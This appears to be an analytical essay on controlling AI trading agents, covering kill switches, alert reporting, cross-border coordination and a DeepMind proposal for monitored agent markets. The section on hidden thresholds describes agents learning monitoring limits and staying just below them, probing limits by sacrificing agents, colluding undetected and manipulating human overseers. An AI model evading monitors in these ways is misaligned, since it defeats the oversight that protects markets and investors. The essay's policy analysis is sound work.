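On 1 August, an exchange could have seen that one member, Knight, suddenly dominated trading in dozens of stocks, but not that Knight's customers had placed only 212 orders. Because Knight was a very large broker, its heavy trading might have had an innocent explanation. Only Knight had the information to be sure, so it is reasonable for the firm to have the duty to act first.

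Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. That was less than 3% of what the firm lost through its own mistake, so the loss was a much stronger reason to install better controls. A firm has no such reason when its program mostly harms others, as in a selling cascade that it starts and leaves early. In such cases, most of the incentive has to come from the regulator's penalty.

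### How an alert becomes a report

Firms respond more slowly to suspected manipulation than to a malfunction. RTS 6 requires real-time risk monitoring to produce alerts within five seconds, while a firm's surveillance for market abuse may produce them at the start of the next trading day. An analyst then looks at the orders, the trader's history and any news that might explain the pattern. If a reasonable suspicion remains, European and British law requires the firm or exchange to send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report without delay, and without telling the suspect. American brokers generally have 30 days from detection to file a similar report with the Treasury's financial crime unit.

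The law requires human analysis at this stage, which limits how many alerts a firm can handle. Suppose its system produces 2,000 alerts a month and an analyst needs ten minutes for each. That is 333 hours of work, enough for two full-time analysts. If they report 20 cases, the other 1,980 alerts look like false alarms, but some may be real cases that the analysts dismissed too quickly.

European rules help here because firms must keep, for five years, their reasons for both reporting and not reporting. A second analyst could re-examine 200 randomly chosen dismissed alerts. Even if all 200 are harmless, the share of wrongly dismissed alerts could be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence). That would be about 30 missed cases a month, more than the firm reported. The FCA publishes the number of reports it receives, but nobody can tell from that number whether firms are dismissing the right alerts.

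AI agents will make the reports harder to write. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee noted in November 2026 that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. An analyst who can't tell whom the system represented has nobody to name in the report. The committee also regards liability and compensation for agents' transactions as unresolved.

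### Human approval and market-wide stops

Breeden told central bankers in June that having a person approve everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic. Knight's router, for example, made about 1,500 trades a second. If a person needed five seconds to approve each one, Knight would have needed more than 7,000 people working at once.

There were only 212 original customer orders, so a person could easily have approved each one, but this would have achieved nothing because the orders were sound and the fault came afterwards. Approving an agent's plan has the same problem if the agent carries it out differently or passes parts of it to other agents.

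Breeden concluded that supervisors have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what AI models do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She asked whether markets need a new safeguard, modelled on circuit breakers and kill switches, to restrict or halt all trading when faulty AI models set off a collapse. She suggested that simulations such as Project Logos could explore this, along with building public policy goals into agents' objectives. Her colleague Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has since called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

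A market-wide stop can halt everyone or only the agents that run on a faulty model. Halting everyone is simple, and exchanges already do it when an index falls far enough. Halting only those agents would let others keep trading, but it requires a register or identifier showing which orders come from the faulty model, and no such system covers the market today.

Even with identifiers, a selective stop could backfire. Suppose the order book for the invented share holds bids for 2,000 shares, 1,000 of them from market makers that use the faulty model. Stopping every agent on the model would remove half of the bids just as people were trying to sell. The official report on the flash crash of 6 May 2010 found that many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices moved sharply, which withdrew liquidity in a similar way. It might be better to block only the affected agents' sales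 and leave their bids, although those bids would still come from the faulty model.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has become more concerned over time. In a 2024 speech he warned that semi-autonomous trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet, and that if it did find a problem, it would usually speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In his speech "Principals and Agents" on 11 November 2026 (Bank of England, *Speeches*), he warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski,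 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

The committee still considers the use of such agents in critical financial functions limited, so Hall's warning concerns possible future use. The procedure he described in 2025 suits a problem that builds over months, such as many firms adopting the same model. It would be far too slow for one that unfolds in 45 minutes, so firms and exchanges need instructions for those cases in advance.

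Supervisors also want faster tools of their own. Breeden suggested that AI agents could combine many kinds of data to work out how current conditions might go wrong, perhaps with a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the financial system. This would help supervisors prepare those instructions. The twin would be less useful during a crisis unless it received live data on firms' positions.

### Google DeepMind's plan for monitored markets

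*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a paper by five Google DeepMind researchers, describes what a market might look like if its designers planned for AI agents from the start. The researchers are mainly concerned that general, human-level abilities could first emerge from a network of specialised AI agents, even if no single agent had them. They propose that agents trade in "sandbox" economies with controlled connections to the outside world. Much of the proposal would also apply to ordinary market harm.

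Every agent, including any that other agents help create, would carry a cryptographic identifier tied to a verified legal owner. An agent would deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to an insurance pool or the injured party.

The circuit breakers in this market would track more than prices. Triggers could include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking over a resource, or an unusual rate of new tools. The response would come in steps:

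1. The market raises transaction costs or limits the message rate for particular agents or sub-markets.
2. If that isn't enough, it pauses all non-essential activity.
3. A halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis.
4. Full activity resumes once the overseers have classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

Automated overseers could have permission to stop agents without waiting for human approval, because people may react too slowly. The system would also need to track the tasks an agent delegates so that a stop reaches those too. Otherwise, stopping a fund's main agent might leave its helpers selling. The system would also need a safe way to restart agents after a false alarm.

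Step 4 may be the weakest part of the plan. Experts needed months to explain the Flash Crash and still disagreed. If a market had to stay closed until somebody classified the anomaly, it could stay closed for months, and the overseers would face pressure to choose a reassuring label. A time limit followed by a cautious reopening, such as lower message rates for the first hour, seems more practical.

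Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed. They also warn that safety checks use computing power and time, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. They propose certifying safe agents and hope that customers will pay more for them, but customers have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. Requiring certification for entry, as the plan does for some properties, would work better, provided that agents can't trade somewhere else.

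### Hidden and published thresholds

The proposal's most contentious feature is secrecy. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn a fixed threshold and stay just below it, for instance by spacing out their transactions to avoid a circuit breaker. They therefore want triggers that change and are hidden from participants, as with financial audits. They would also withhold information about how the monitoring works.

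Suppose a market stops any agent that sends more than 100 orders a second. If it publishes this limit, a manipulative agent will send 99 and never trigger a stop. If the market instead draws a new secret limit each day, with every value between 60 and 100 equally likely, that agent will be stopped on 97.5% of days. To keep its risk to 5% a day, it can send no more than 62 orders a second. But an honest market maker that needs to send 80 will also be stopped on half of all days.

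The limit has to keep changing because agents can find a fixed one by experiment. If the limit is between 1 and 1,000, an agent that tries the middle of the remaining range each time will find it in about ten attempts. An owner with many agents could sacrifice a few to learn the limit for the rest. Identifiers tied to owners, and bonds that the owner can lose, would make such experiments more expensive.

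Secrecy causes problems beyond false stops. A firm can't test its program against a rule it can't read, and market makers may stay away from a market that might freeze them without warning. An exchange could apply a hidden limit more gently to its best customers, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. Mistakes in the limit would also last longer because fewer people could spot them. American exchanges replaced their trading-halt limits after 1997 partly because everyone could see that the old ones had closed the market after a modest fall.

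Hiding a threshold is more useful when it applies to an indirect sign of harm than when it applies to the harm itself. A price band measures the harm directly, so a trader who stays just inside it is serving the rule's purpose. The band might attract selling as the price approaches it, but that is a reason for placing it well rather than hiding it. An order rate is only an indirect sign of manipulation, and an agent that knows the limit can stay below it and still manipulate the price.

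A market could give agents' owners due process while keeping its exact thresholds secret. It could publish which conduct it forbids, what it measures and how long a stop can last, much as tax authorities publish the tax law but not how they choose whom to audit. After a stop, the agent's owner should promptly get the reasons and a quick appeal. An independent auditor should have the current thresholds, and the market could publish old ones after replacing them so that researchers can count the false alarms. Taking an agent's bond is a punishment, so the market should do it only when the agent has broken a published rule.

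### Which responses to automate

Knight lost about $10 million a minute. If an employee had taken five minutes to confirm the fault before stopping the router, the firm would have lost about $51 million. A program that stopped the router after one second would have limited the loss to about $170,000. Even if a needless five-minute stop cost as much as $10 million (an invented figure), stopping first would be worthwhile whenever the alarm had more than about a 16% chance of being real.

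Speed alone doesn't justify automation. The crypto exchanges that sold their customers' collateral on 10 October 2025 responded very quickly, but their sales drove prices down further. Unlike a router shutdown, those sales can't be reversed.

| Response | Useful within | Can it be undone? | Cost if the alarm is false | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one order | Milliseconds | Yes, the sender can try again | Usually small | A program |
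| Limit an agent's message rate | Milliseconds to seconds | Yes | Small, higher for market makers | A program |
| Stop one program and cancel its open orders | Seconds | Mostly, though it may miss trades | Moderate, mainly for one firm | A program, with a person to restart it |
| Pause a whole market | Seconds to minutes | Trading can resume, but missed trades are lost | High, for everyone | A program with published limits |
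| Sell an agent's positions | Seconds to hours | No | Possibly very high | A person where time allows |
| Cancel completed trades | Hours | Rarely | High for anyone who relied on them | People, under published rules |
| Fine or ban a trader | Months | Partly, on appeal | High for one person or firm | People, after a hearing |

People are often the better choice for restarting, since losses have stopped growing by then and there is time to think. But people need instructions too. Knight's staff made matters worse by attempting a repair during live trading, and the SEC faulted the firm for having no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An instruction to disconnect the system before looking for the fault would have been enough.

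People who make these decisions also need protection from the agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents might manipulate human overseers or overwhelm them with information. Overload can happen without any intent, as when 97 automatic emails went unnoticed.

### When nobody sees the whole event

Knight Capital held all the relevant records itself. Suppose instead that 40 funds in London trade on a German exchange using agents that run on one American company's model, and an update makes the model misread an economic report. Each fund sees only its own losses. The exchange sees heavy selling by the funds but not that they share a model. The model's provider sees a surge of requests but may not see any trades.

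Their powers are just as divided. British regulators can give orders to the funds, and German regulators can give orders to the exchange. The provider could switch off the model for everyone within minutes, but hospitals and airlines might also be using it, and the provider has no duty to protect the German share market. If each waits for the others to confirm the cause, the selling will continue.

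No single body is responsible for such an event as a whole. Breeden wants the G7 countries and the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries, to build cooperation before a crisis, because problems can cross borders through shared technology and global institutions. The Board has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. According to Business Quarter, they cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. They mostly concern how each institution runs its own affairs. They would make a faulty update less likely, but they wouldn't settle who should stop the 40 funds.

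Tomašev and colleagues call for common safety standards across countries, so that dangerous agents have no refuge, and for several independent bodies with the authority to intervene. They also warn that whoever captured a single central authority, whether a company, a government or the agents themselves, could switch off the safeguards or use them as a weapon. Having several overseers reduces that risk but brings back the problem of each waiting for another to act.

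A workable arrangement would give each party a duty to act on what it can see. The funds would stop at their own loss limits and the exchange at its price limits, without waiting for a diagnosis. The provider would have to tell a named contact at the regulators about any major update and any sign that it had gone wrong. One regulator, probably the exchange's, would coordinate the restart. The funds and the exchange can do their part under existing rules, but the duties for the provider and the coordinator would need new law or an agreement between countries.
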